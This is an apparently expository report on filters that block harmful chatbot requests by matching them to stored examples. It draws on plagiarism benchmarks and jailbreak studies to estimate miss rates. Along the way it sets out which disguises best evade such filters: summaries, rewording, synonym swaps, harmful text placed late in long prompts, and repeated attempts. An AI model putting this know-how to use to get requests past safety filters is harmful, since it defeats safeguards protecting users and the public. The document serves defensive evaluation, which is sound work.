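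GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters), Qwen 3.5 (27 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and a version of DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion) wrote 898 usable papers, from which the organisers selected 200. Of these, 32 had two sources, 122 had three and 46 had four. Teams had to find the sources in a collection of 100,000 articles, although Guo and colleagues, who worked with the same 200 papers, count 86,822.

The table shows the best run from each of three teams and the three baselines. Recall is the share of a paper's true sources that appear in the first 10 or 100 results. The last column is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first true source. A system that always ranked a true source first would score 1.

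| System | Method | Recall, top 10 | Recall, top 100 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLP | BM25 and embeddings, one query per sentence | 0.854 | 0.963 | 0.976 |
| ENGsTF | BM25 and embeddings, then reranking | 0.671 | 0.840 | 0.908 |
| FosuAI | BM25, one query per paragraph | 0.630 | – | 0.935 |
| BM25 baseline | Whole document | 0.577 | 0.782 | 0.832 |
| Linq baseline | Embedding of the whole document | 0.445 | 0.726 | 0.699 |
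| Number baseline | Shared numbers | 0.170 | 0.220 | 0.321 |

The Linq model, which had the highest recall in PAN's 2025 task when it compared paragraphs, lost to BM25 here.

A filter needs only one match to block a request, but high reciprocal ranks don't show that it would block the right requests. A search system always returns its ten best candidates, whereas a filter also has to decide whether the best one is close enough. PAN 2026 didn't test that decision. According to PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection 2026* (2026), every suspicious document draws on at least two sources, so the test included no innocent documents and couldn't measure a false alarm rate.

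### Why rare terms and single sentences worked

Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute BM25's good result mainly to the subject matter. About two-thirds of the papers had a source in physics and nearly a third had one in computer science, and articles in these fields use many precise terms that have no synonyms. The models kept these terms even when they rewrote all the surrounding text, and the papers were long enough to contain several. Instructing the models not to invent experiments, datasets or results probably helped too. The organisers expected the models to keep numbers for the same reason, but matching numbers alone found only 17% of the sources.

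BM25 is also less affected by dilution than an embedding is. It adds up a score for each shared word, so a rare term adds the same amount whether the query has 20 other words or 2,000. An embedding averages over the text, so each sentence contributes less as the text grows.

JLP's system ran each sentence of the suspicious paper as a separate query against a BM25 index of whole articles and an embedding index of paragraphs, then combined the ranked lists. The team compared queries of different lengths on 200 merged papers it had made to tune the system. Single sentences worked better than every longer unit, including groups of up to ten sentences and the whole document. A sentence in a merged paper often comes from one source, while a longer passage is more likely to mix several.

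The usual way to combine such lists is reciprocal rank fusion, in which each list adds 1/(c + rank) to an article's score. With c = 60, the value that Guo and colleagues used, an article that ranks first for five sentences gets 5/61, or 0.082, while one that ranks first for a single sentence gets 0.016. Weak evidence from many sentences therefore adds up. A filter that split a request into sentences but kept only the highest score would lose this benefit. Even a filter that added the scores would have few to add for a short request.

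Guo and colleagues' tests on the same papers confirm that the unit of comparison matters. The table gives recall in the top ten.

| Method | Query: whole document | Query: single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 0.52 | 0.73 |

Both BGE-M3 versions searched the same chunks of the source articles, so the gain must come from how they divided and encoded the suspicious paper. Even the whole-document version used up to three chunks per paper, so a single embedding might have done worse. The Linq model reached 0.84 when Guo and colleagues gave it single sentences, nearly double the 0.445 of PAN's baseline, although they had also split the source articles into chunks. The same model went from scoring below BM25 to nearly matching the winning system, with no change in its ability to recognise a paraphrase. Reranking by description-length gain, averaged over only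 the 2% of tokens with the largest gains, raised Guo and colleagues' best result to 0.90.

### Sources that fade, and papers chosen for their traces

The first two articles in each chain were the hardest to find. If every merge gave equal weight to its two inputs, half the content of a paper with four sources would come from the fourth article, a quarter from the third and an eighth from each of the first two. The models had also rewritten the early articles three times and the last one only once. For papers with three sources, most teams' top ten often included the last source but neither of the first two. JLP's system didn't have this weakness, which suggests that single-sentence queries can find the few sentences that an early source still contributes.

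The two smallest models, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, made early sources harder to trace. Teams had lower overall ranking scores on these models' papers, but they ranked the first true source about as high as they did for the larger models. Greiner-Petter and colleagues infer that the smaller models lost more of the earlier material. A weak model may therefore disguise a text less well, as the PAN 2025 results suggested, but still make its sources harder to find because it leaves out more of their material.

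These recall figures are probably too high for merged texts in general, because the organisers selected papers whose sources were still recoverable. They first removed roughly the shortest 30% of each model's papers. Two other language models then scored the rest on five criteria, including the number of distinctive clues to the sources, visible traces of at least two sources, and the spread of clues across sections. A third model used the scores to choose 50 of each writing model's papers. The criteria penalised papers that were too easy, but also removed many that were nearly untraceable. One that remained was a paper about digital health tools, whose sources were about turning stories into video and about computer vision. No system found either source.

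Greiner-Petter and colleagues also made a second set without this selection. They gave GPT-OSS three full articles at a time and had it write a combined paper, with guidance only on length. After removing faulty outputs, they had 543 papers. The results below come from the corrected version of the overview because the original included invalid queries in this set. JLP submitted no code that the organisers could run on this set.

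| System | Recall, top 10: selected set | Recall, top 10: one-shot set | Reciprocal rank: selected set | Reciprocal rank: one-shot set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FosuAI | 0.630 | 0.775 | 0.935 | 0.774 |
| ENGsTF (E5 and BM25) | 0.612 | 0.774 | 0.876 | 0.767 |
| BM25 baseline | 0.577 | 0.550 | 0.832 | 0.570 |
| Linq baseline | 0.445 | 0.533 | 0.699 | 0.558 |

Most systems found a larger share of the sources in the one-shot set but were less likely to rank any true source first. This is most likely because the papers were more uneven. Many kept clear traces of all three articles, which had gone through only one rewrite, while others kept almost nothing. Using GPT-OSS may also have raised recall, since its papers were among the easier ones to trace in the selected set.

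A missed source in the one-shot set could mean that the system failed or that the model had not used the article. Greiner-Petter and colleagues doubt that all of these papers contain enough traceable material to count as plagiarism, so they kept the selected set as the main test. This doubt does not carry over exactly to misuse filters, because a request can be for the same harmful thing even after it loses all resemblance to a known example, whereas a paper that retains nothing of an article no longer plagiarises it.

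### kNNGuard on long prompts

In November 2026, Ronchetti measured how prompt length affects an actual misuse filter, kNNGuard. The filter bases its activation and embedding scores on 100 stored examples, normally of at most 256 tokens each. Ronchetti grouped harmful and harmless prompts from a safety dataset by length and calculated the AUROC for each group (random guessing scores 0.5). The figures are averages over two language models with about 4 billion parameters each.

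| Prompt length in tokens | Activation score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 | 0.742 | 0.778 |
| 257 to 1,000 | 0.682 | 0.773 |
| More than 1,000 | 0.554 | 0.721 |

On the longest prompts, the activation score was only slightly better than chance. Ronchetti gives two reasons. A single list of activations has to represent thousands of tokens, which dilutes the signal. Activations at the last token also change systematically with length, whatever the prompt is about, so a long prompt lies far from all the short examples. A second dataset tests whether answers agree with a source passage. With one of the two models, the average activations of short acceptable inputs in this dataset had a cosine similarity of 0.84 to those of the acceptable examples in the bank, compared with 0.26 for long acceptable inputs.

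The embedding score held up much better, at 0.785 on the longest safety prompts, because the embedding model discards everything after the first 256 tokens. It therefore compared short openings with examples that were also short. That worked only because these prompts were harmful from beginning to end. When Ronchetti scored the first, middle and last 256 tokens separately, all three distinguished harmful from harmless prompts about equally well. The dataset therefore doesn't test a short harmful passage inside a long harmless text, and the embedding model would miss such a passage if it came after the first 256 tokens.

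Ronchetti then tried several repairs, none of which required any training. The table shows AUROC on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens.

| Version | Activation score | Embedding score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| One bank of short and long examples | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate banks for short and long prompts | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
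| Separate banks, embedding of the full prompt | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| Separate banks, scores by window | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

With separate banks, the software counts a prompt's tokens and compares the prompt with examples of similar length. This takes no extra time and leaves the results on short prompts unchanged. The single mixed bank lowered the combined AUROC on short prompts from 0.778 to about 0.75, because it standardised short and long activations together.

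Windowed scoring addresses dilution. The software takes the activations at every 256th token, compares each set with the bank, and averages the two highest scores. A language model computes these activations as it processes the prompt, so one pass is enough. The activations at token 1,024 can draw on all the tokens before it, so the windows aren't fully separate. For the embedding score, the software cuts the prompt into overlapping chunks of about 256 tokens and encodes each one. Windowed scoring raised the activation score's AUROC to 0.828, higher than on short prompts. Long prompts may be easier to classify once the method can use all the evidence they contain.

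The highest combined score, 0.886, came from the version with separate banks and the original embedding model, which still discards everything after the first 256 tokens. An operator who chose this version for its score would have only the weaker activation score to catch a short harmful passage late in a prompt. The windowed version is probably the safer choice where people paste in long documents. It scored 0.853, and the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap.

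Smaller units also give a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If a filter blocked every prompt with at least one window above the threshold, and each window of a harmless prompt had an independent 1% chance of exceeding it, the filter would block 18% of harmless prompts with 20 windows. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring windows resemble each other, but the operator would still have to raise the threshold for long prompts. Averaging the two highest scores reduces the problem because a single high-scoring window counts for less. In Ronchetti's test, this average did slightly better than the highest score alone, with an AUROC of 0.828 against 0.815.

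Windows don't help when the verdict depends on how distant parts of a text relate to each other. On the dataset of answers and source passages, the activation score's AUROC fell from 0.994 on short inputs to 0.556 on long ones. Separate banks raised it only to 0.607, and adding windows lowered it to 0.562. The answer comes at the end of each input, so the activations at earlier tokens contain no information about it. Matching against the library would be difficult in the same way if a pupil pasted in a chapter of *Treasure Island*, then the teacher's instructions for a book report, and finally "Please do this for me", since no single part of that message closely resembles the exemplar.

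## Estimating a filter's failure rate from plagiarism benchmarks

The share of harmful requests that get past a filter depends on how often users disguise them and how often each disguise works. An operator can only guess how often users disguise requests, because the filter's logs leave out the ones that got through. PAN has measured how often each disguise works against plagiarism detectors. Its 2014 competition is the best place to start, because the organisers ran 29 detectors from three years on the same test collection and reported recall separately for each disguise.

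### Recall by disguise in 2014

Potthast and colleagues reused the 2013 test collection, which has 5,185 pairs of documents and four kinds of plagiarism. The first is verbatim copying. For the second, software shuffled, added, deleted and replaced words at random, often producing nonsense. For the third, the organisers translated passages through up to three other languages and back, using three different translation services because a single one changed the text too little. For the fourth, they inserted human-written summaries of news articles, each about 100 words long, into other articles.

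The table gives recall, averaged over cases, for PAN's simple baseline, the overall winner (by Sanchez-Perez and colleagues) and two other detectors.

| Detector | Verbatim | Random edits | Cyclic translation | Summary | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram baseline | 0.9996 | 0.042 | 0.088 | 0.036 | 0.342 |
| Sanchez-Perez, 2014 | 0.979 | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.413 | 0.879 |
| Shrestha, 2014 | 0.974 | 0.832 | 0.853 | 0.089 | 0.838 |
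| Suchomel, 2013 | 0.996 | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.563 | 0.766 |

The baseline looks for shared runs of words, so it finds almost every verbatim copy but almost nothing else. The winner compares sentences by their TF-IDF weights and accepts a match if two similarity scores both exceed 0.33. Shuffling the words within a sentence doesn't affect that comparison, and a sentence can lose many of its words before the scores fall below 0.33. The winner switches to a more permissive setting when the source passage is more than three times as long as the suspicious one, as it usually is with a summary.

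Potthast and colleagues advise caution about the 2014 entries, because the test passages were already public and some teams may have tuned their software on them. The detectors' recall on new text might be lower.

### From recall to a failure rate

If sᵢ is the share of harmful requests that use disguise i, and rᵢ is the filter's recall on that disguise, then

expected miss rate = s₁(1 − r₁) + s₂(1 − r₂) + …

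with undisguised requests counted as one of the groups. Suppose that 50% of harmful requests are verbatim copies of exemplars, 30% have random edits, 10% have gone through cyclic translation and 10% are summaries. These shares are invented, and the calculation also assumes that a filter would have the same recall as a plagiarism detector. For a filter that works like the baseline, the expected miss rate is

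0.5 × 0.0004 + 0.3 × 0.958 + 0.1 × 0.912 + 0.1 × 0.964 = 0.475,

or about 48%. For one that works like the winner, it is

0.5 × 0.021 + 0.3 × 0.139 + 0.1 × 0.110 + 0.1 × 0.587 = 0.122,

or about 12%. The baseline misses nearly all of the disguised half. The winner's misses are less evenly spread, with summaries making up a tenth of the requests but almost half of the misses.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumed share of each type of request. If 90% of the requests were verbatim and the other 10% were divided in the same proportions as before, the baseline would miss about 10% and the winner 4%. If every request were a summary, the baseline would miss 96% and the winner 59%.

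PAN's scores show the same effect. In the 2010 collection described by Potthast and colleagues, 40% of the cases were verbatim copies, and the winning detector had a recall of 0.69. In 2011, the organisers cut the verbatim share to 18% and added more disguised cases, and the winner's recall was 0.40. The two winners were different programs, but Potthast and colleagues attribute the general drop in scores to the harder collection, not to worse software. The organisers made the change because detectors no longer had trouble with verbatim copies, and high average scores could make people think plagiarism detection was nearly solved. The average recall a vendor reports for a misuse filter could mislead in the same way, unless the vendor also reports what share of the test requests were disguised.

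### When the user chooses the disguise

A weighted average suits users who don't know about the filter, such as a pupil who asks for a book report in the first words that come to mind. Someone trying to get past the filter will prefer whichever disguise works best. As more users do this, the average moves towards the highest miss rate among the table's columns.

| Detector | Missed with the invented mix | Missed with the weakest column |
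|---|---|---|
| N-gram baseline | 48% | 96% |
| Sanchez-Perez, 2014 | 12% | 59% |
| Shrestha, 2014 | 17% | 91% |
| Suchomel, 2013 | 17% | 44% |

Every detector does worst on summaries. An operator who looked only at the average would see no difference between the Shrestha and Suchomel detectors, but Shrestha's misses about twice as many summaries as Suchomel's. The Suchomel detector may gain this advantage by raising more false alarms, since its precision on the whole collection was 0.73, against 0.86 for Shrestha's.

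The worst figure overstates the failure rate for most traffic, because many users make no effort to evade a filter and those who do may not know its weakness. A disguise also has to leave the request clear enough for the chatbot to answer. But the average is of little use to an operator worried mainly about a few determined people. Raising recall on verbatim copies from 98% to 100% would lower the winner's average miss rate by one percentage point without hindering those people at all.

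### Repeated attempts

A user whose request is blocked can try again with different wording. If each attempt has the same probability m of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

With m at 12%, this is 47% for five attempts and 72% for ten. With m at 59%, it is already 83% for two.

Independence is a strong assumption. A filter normally gives the same verdict each time it receives the same text, so repeating a blocked request word for word does not help. Different wordings of one request also tend to get similar scores, because they share a subject and often some vocabulary. Suppose that half of all requests are easy to catch, with a 2% chance of escaping on each attempt, and half are harder, with a 22% chance. The average chance per attempt is still 12%, but the chance of at least one escape in ten attempts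 falls from 72% to 55%.

PAN's 2014 source-retrieval task gives some idea of how far real misses depart from independence. If the six programs submitted that year had missed sources independently, only about 3% of the sources would have been missed by all six. Potthast and colleagues found that combining all the submitted programs would have reached an average recall of 0.85, which leaves 15% undetected. That test put one document through several programs, whereas a persistent user puts several versions of a request through one filter. In both situations, some items are hard to catch and others easy, so an extra program or version adds less than the formula predicts.

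A user may learn something from each refusal, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed. Several blocked requests from one account also warn the operator of possible misuse. If the operator suspends an account after three blocked requests, a user with a 12% chance of getting past the filter on each attempt has a 32% chance of succeeding before suspension (again assuming independence). With a 59% chance per attempt, that rises to 93%, so suspending accounts works best when the filter already catches most attempts.

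### One match is enough

PAN measures recall in characters, but a filter only has to decide whether to block the whole request, so 41% recall on summaries could correspond to different failure rates. A filter that worked the same way as the detector might catch every summary if the detector found 41% of the text of each one, but would miss 59% of them if it found 41% of the summaries in full and nothing of the rest.

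Potthast and colleagues introduced two measures in 2014 that help distinguish these possibilities. At the case level, a plagiarised passage counts as found if the detector marks more than half of it and more than half of the text marked in a detection is correct. At the document level, a pair of documents counts as found if the detector finds at least one passage in it to that standard. The table gives recall at each level.

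| Detector | Characters | Cases | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram baseline | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Sanchez-Perez, 2014 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Shrestha, 2014 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Suchomel, 2013 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Glinos, 2014 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Each detector's figures are close together, which suggests that detectors usually find most of a passage or very little of it. Character recall is therefore a reasonable substitute for the share of passages found. The largest gain in the table is nine percentage points, for the Glinos detector at the document level. The baseline does slightly worse on the new measures because a passage doesn't count as found when the baseline detects less than half of it.

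A filter doesn't need to detect even half of a passage. Potthast and colleagues chose the one-half threshold as a reasonable compromise for the time being, and a lower one would raise case-level recall. They also didn't break these results down by type of disguise, so the results don't show case-level recall for summaries.

The detectors' minimum lengths could cause errors in the other direction. The winner discards any match shorter than 150 characters, and Glinos's software requires at least 40 words. Both would ignore even a verbatim copy of the library's 39-character exemplar "Write my book report on Treasure Island", while an exemplar-matching filter would give the copy a perfect score. The high figures for verbatim copies therefore hold for filters too, but for a different reason, and the figures for disguised text are weak evidence about requests this short.

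### The summary column depends on the length of the source

The worst-case estimate uses the summary column, which turns out to be the least reliable of the four. Belyy, Dubova and Nekrasov (2018), in *Improved Evaluation Framework for Complex Plagiarism Detection*, traced the problem to the way PAN calculates recall. For each case, it adds the characters found in the plagiarised passage to those found in the source, then divides by the combined length of the two:

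recall = (found in passage + found in source) / (length of passage + length of source).

In one of the summary test sets, the summaries averaged 627 characters and their source articles 5,318, and PAN counts the whole article as the source. About 89% of the score therefore depends on how much of the article the detector marks, and 11% on how much of the summary it finds.

To show how badly this could distort recall, Belyy and colleagues wrote a simple program that marks the one sentence in the suspicious document that shares the largest proportion of its words with the source, and treats the whole source article as its origin. Its recall on this test set was 0.81, compared with 0.42 for the 2014 winner. They then corrected the measure by removing the part of the score that a detector gets automatically because of the lengths of the texts. For these summaries, the corrected score depends only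 on the summary, not the source. After the correction, the simple program's recall fell to 0.17, while the 2014 winner's rose to 0.64.

A summary corresponds to the disguised request, and its source to the known example. A filter doesn't have to mark which parts of the known example a request came from, so the corrected figure is a better estimate of its miss rate. The correction lowers the winner's miss rate on summaries from 59% to 36%. With the invented mix, it lowers the winner's expected miss rate only from 12% to 10%, so it matters mainly for users who choose their disguise.

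A 2018 version of the winning software, with settings tuned by a genetic algorithm, had a corrected recall of 0.91 on summaries, which would leave only 9% of them undetected. The poor 2014 results on summaries were therefore not a permanent limit on matching. But the software's developers used PAN's summary collections both to develop and to test it, so the result doesn't show that the same settings would work on other summaries, let alone on requests to a chatbot.

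### How requests differ from plagiarised passages

PAN's disguises only roughly match what users do. Randomly edited text may be too garbled for a chatbot to answer, and a single column for random edits combines results that vary widely. In the 2011 competition, Potthast and colleagues tested light and heavy random edits separately. The winner's recall was 0.56 on light edits, 0.08 on heavy ones and 0.33 on human paraphrases. The next two detectors also did worse on human paraphrases than on light edits, but better than on heavy ones. The 2014 winner's recall of 0.86 on random edits could therefore be much too optimistic as an estimate for people's own rewording.

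Requests can also vary more than plagiarised passages, because a request only has to keep its purpose. The pupil who asks for 500 words on Jim Hawkins and Long John Silver has copied nothing from the example in the filter's library. Plagiarism benchmarks contain no cases like this, so their miss rates leave out what may be the hardest requests to match.

PAN's organisers made their disguises first, and the teams then built detectors with examples to practise on. A misuse filter's operator instead sets the exemplars and threshold first, and users can then respond. Harmful requests are also probably much rarer than plagiarism is in PAN's collections, so a filter needs a stricter threshold than the detectors did and will miss more.

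Other differences make a filter's job easier. A plagiarism detector has to find the right source, but a filter can block a request that resembles any exemplar of the same kind of harm. Suppose a bank contains three exemplars that ask for a book report in different words, and each has a 41% chance of matching a disguised request. If the chances were independent, at least one would match 79% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a request far from one of these exemplars is probably far from the others too. Some matches that count as errors in plagiarism detection would also be correct for a filter. If two pupils independently write requests for a report on *Treasure Island*, neither has copied the other, but the library wants to block both.

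Nobody has measured how large these opposing errors are for misuse filters. For a short request in a user's own words, the plagiarism figures are probably too optimistic, because such a request can differ from every example the operator has thought of. For a long jailbreak prompt that circulates in many slightly different versions, the figures may well be too pessimistic, because a large bank of examples may contain several of those versions.

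### The same detectors on older data

Recall measured on one collection may not hold on another, even when the task stays the same. Greiner-Petter and colleagues tested this by running the systems from PAN's 2025 task on the 2012 collection. The 2025 task used paragraphs that language models had rewritten. The table gives recall and precision with all characters pooled. The yukino team's software wouldn't run on the 2012 collection.

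| System | Recall, 2025 data | Recall, 2012 data | Precision, 2025 data | Precision, 2012 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq baseline | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2 baseline | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| foshan-university | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Llama baseline | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| jrluo | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| PAN 2012 baseline (n-grams) | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

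Based on the Linq model's 2025 result, an operator would expect it to miss 18% of the copied text, but it missed 55% on the older data. Greiner-Petter and colleagues note that the three embedding baselines compared whole paragraphs, while the plagiarism in the older collection doesn't follow paragraph boundaries. This mismatch explains some of the drop. But the foshan-university and chi-zi-zhi-xin-dui teams compared sentences, and their recall fell almost to zero. All these systems used thresholds or classifiers derived from the 2025 data, which consisted entirely of scientific articles. A threshold that suits one kind of text can be far too high or too low for another.

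On the older data, 96% of the text Qwen2 flagged was not plagiarised, although the model looks the most reliable on recall alone, which fell only from 0.57 to 0.49. A filter with such low precision would be useless however many harmful requests it caught.

The n-gram baseline is the only system with higher recall on the older data than on the 2025 collection. The older data contains verbatim copies, which the 2025 collection lacks. For this kind of detector, overall recall mostly measures how much of a collection is verbatim. The baseline has the highest official combined score on the older data, 0.29 against 0.17 for Linq, but only because the score penalizes fragments and Linq reported each case in about eight pieces. Without that penalty, Linq has a slightly higher F₁ score, 0.55 against 0.52. Even so, Linq's lead in recall over the baseline shrank from 74 percentage points on the 2025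 collection to 10 on the older data.

Most entries in 2014 had combined scores above 0.8, and most in 2025 were below 0.6. Greiner-Petter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer task was harder or the newer detectors too simple. Comparing scores from different years therefore doesn't show whether the technology has improved, or how well a current filter would do.

### Rankings and magnitudes that may transfer

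The safest finding to apply to misuse filters is that verbatim copies are easier to catch than disguised ones. This held for the baseline and all 29 detectors in the 2014 comparison, and it follows from how the usual similarity measures work. Heavier disguise also lowered recall, both in 2011 tests that used random edits and in 2025 tests that used language models. A filter will probably also miss more requests as the disguise gets heavier.

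Summaries had the lowest recall for every detector in 2014, but Belyy and colleagues' correction weakens that result, and a short request has little to summarise. The order of the two middle columns isn't reliable either, because the baseline and 20 of the detectors found more of the cyclic translations than of the random edits, while the other nine found more of the random edits.

One miss rate from the plagiarism benchmarks probably does apply to misuse filters. A filter that looks only for shared runs of several words will probably miss about 90% or more of thoroughly disguised requests. The n-gram baseline missed 91% to 96% of each kind of disguised text in the 2013 collection and 92% of the copied text in 2025. The rates were similar even though software had disguised the 2013 text by crude editing and translation, while language models had rewritten the 2025 text.

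The figures for more capable methods don't transfer to misuse filters. The winner's 12% and 59% come from software more than a decade old, and Guo and colleagues' description-length gain method has since found 97% of plagiarised documents in a test based on the 2025 data. The rankings of particular systems aren't stable either. The Linq model led in 2025 but ranked below BM25 in the 2026 task run by Greiner-Petter and colleagues, so an operator can't use these results to choose a filter's embedding model.

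An operator can use its own recall values in the formula for the expected miss rate instead of PAN's. The library could have people write 100 disguised requests of each kind and count how many its filter misses. If it missed 12 of the 100 rewordings, the true miss rate for similar rewordings would probably lie between 7% and 20%. Each kind of disguise needs its own sample, because a good average across all kinds could hide a high miss rate for one of them.

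## What direct tests of misuse filters show

The best check on the plagiarism figures would be to take one filter that matches requests to known examples, disguise the same harmful requests by rewording, translation and restructuring, and count how many of each get through. Published experiments do parts of this. One rewords prompts until they no longer match the stored examples, and several measure how well filters detect a new version of a previously seen strategy. The closest comparison of different disguises tested whether chatbots themselves refused the requests, rather than whether a filter caught them.

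### Rewording against a bank of stored prompts

The most direct test of rewording comes from Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*. Their filter first scores each new prompt by its three closest matches among about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts. If the prompt passes, a language model compares it with summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreak strategies. The last stage compares the chatbot's answer with about 900 stored harmful answers.

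The team had another language model swap synonyms into 1,440 jailbreak prompts until the match score fell below the threshold, for up to 20 rounds.

| Outcome | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exemplar matching | – | 16.1% |
| Also passed the language model's check | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Obtained a harmful answer | 4.9% | 1.4% |

After the rewording, 84% of the prompts still matched the bank. The 16.1% miss rate is close to those of PAN's 2014 winner on random edits (14%) and cyclic translation (11%), but the agreement is probably a coincidence. Swapping synonyms changes a prompt fairly little, and a long jailbreak prompt leaves plenty of other text to match. The misses may also include prompts that scored below the threshold before rewording.

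Rewording made the attacks less successful overall. Chang and colleagues suggest that changing a prompt to lower its similarity may also remove what made it work as a jailbreak. This fits the earlier point that a disguise has to leave the request usable. But the rewording targeted only the first stage, and someone who kept trying against the whole filter might do better.

In another experiment, the filter started with an empty bank and added each prompt that it missed but the last stage caught. It soon caught nearly every prompt from strategies that reuse a fixed template. It did much worse on two strategies in which a language model writes each prompt from scratch. On a mixture of all the strategies, the share of prompts caught rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. The bank therefore needs many more examples when the wording keeps changing than when a template recurs.

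The filter also blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. One asked for a simple debugging exercise for interns and matched a stored prompt that told the chatbot to act as a "Coding Mentor". Another asked for a day's itinerary in Rome and matched a stored request for a travel plan. Both stored prompts look harmless, so the fault seems to lie in the bank's labels. Both prompts came from a public collection of supposed jailbreaks from internet forums. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) checked 2,674 prompts from that collection for *JailbreaksOverTime* and kept only about 900. Some of the rest were harmful but unsuitable for their purposes, while others were harmless or just notes to the user. A trained classifier can partly average out a few wrong labels, but in a plain nearest-example filter, each harmless prompt mislabelled as a jailbreak blocks every request that resembles it.

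### Known strategies and unseen variants

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) introduced RapidResponseBench, a benchmark that simulates an operator who has just discovered a new kind of attack. It covers six jailbreak strategies. The benchmark gives the defence a few successful examples of each strategy, then tests it on new prompts that use the same strategy for other harmful requests. It also tests the defence on an unseen variant of each strategy, because attackers are likely to adapt once the operator blocks the original. Peng and colleagues protected three chatbots with the same guard model and compared five ways of using the examples.

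| Defence | Use of the examples |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Trains the guard model further on them |
| Pattern matching | A language model writes text patterns that match them |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on their embeddings |
| Guard with retrieved examples | Shows the guard the five most similar ones |
| Defensive suffix | Adds a reminder of the chatbot's principles to the request |

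Given one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard, which was the best defence, reduced the attack success rate (the share of attacks that obtain a harmful answer) by 99.6% on known strategies and 93.6% on unseen variants. Of every 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded before the update, about four still succeeded if they used a known strategy and 64, or 16 times as many, if they used a variant.

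Pattern matching also did very well on known strategies, cutting attack success more than 15-fold with just one example. But it and the embedding classifier lost more of their effectiveness on variants than either version of the guard model did. The plagiarism results would suggest this larger loss for pattern matching, which depends on the exact form of a text.

None of the five defences is a pure exemplar-matching filter. The embedding classifier's result is weaker evidence about exemplar matching because the classifier doesn't look up the nearest example. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. A nearest-example filter using the same embeddings could do better or worse. The guard with retrieved examples looks up similar examples, but a language model then classifies the request.

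The defences also had different false alarm rates. Peng and colleagues adjusted the fine-tuned guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate at its previous level, but made no such adjustment to the other defences. These differences make the ranking of the other defences less certain, but they don't explain the fine-tuned guard's lead, because that guard also caused the smallest rise in refusals of harmless requests.

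### Generating variants of an observed attack

All five defences used proliferation, the automatic generation of variants of an observed example. A language model receives one successful jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to a different harmful request. The library could similarly expand its example "Write my book report on Treasure Island" by generating the same request for other books.

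Peng and colleagues made 1,000 proliferation attempts for each strategy. To measure the benefit, they also trained the defences with fewer attempts or none, repeating examples to keep the amount of training data the same. Averaged over known strategies and variants, attack success against the fine-tuned guard fell from 12% without proliferation to about 1.3% with all 1,000 attempts. Against pattern matching and the embedding classifier, it only roughly halved. Writing the variants with the strongest model instead of the weakest cut attack success against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, but barely helped the other defences.

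There are reasons to expect less from proliferation when it fills an exemplar bank than when it supplies training data. It keeps the strategy and changes the request, so it extends the bank to new subjects more than to new disguises. Krishna and colleagues' results on large stores of text suggest that a larger bank also needs a higher threshold to avoid extra false alarms. The generating model also sometimes failed, producing outputs that were no longer harmful requests. Such an output is a small error in a training set of thousands, but in a bank it makes the filter block innocent requests that resemble it.

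### How detection decays as attacks change

RapidResponseBench tests one change to each jailbreak strategy. Piet and colleagues followed changes over ten months of 2023, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated. They trained a 3-billion-parameter guard model on the first month and did not update it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts on the past week's requests as labels. With the threshold set for a 0.1% false alarm rate, the detector that wasn't retrained caught 95.8% of the jailbreaks, and the retrained one caught 99.7%. Retraining on human labels also gave 99.7%, so in this test human labels added nothing after the first month. Piet and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks changing slowly enough that the detector could correctly label each week's new ones from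 their similarity to old ones.

Retraining the detector each week on its own verdicts did not help when it started with too little data, because it made too many mistakes at first and then learned from them. With only one week of human labels, the retrained detector had a recall of 97.5% at a 1% false alarm rate, slightly worse than the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained. With human labels throughout, recall was 99.8%.

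An exemplar-matching filter could update itself similarly, by adding each request it blocks to the bank. This might let it follow a template that changes gradually, because each version would only need to resemble the one before. But every false alarm would also enter the bank and could cause others. Piet and colleagues didn't test such a filter, and their data would overstate how well it works. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates, sampled according to their popularity on a website and combined with different harmful requests, so each template appears about 40 times on average. The attackers also didn't try to evade this particular detector.

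### Finding new attacks by their effects

Slow change doesn't help filters catch attacks unlike any seen before. To catch these, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that checks what a prompt does rather than whether it resembles past attacks. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, a language model separates the jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. The monitor then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends them to a small model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor labels the prompt a jailbreak.

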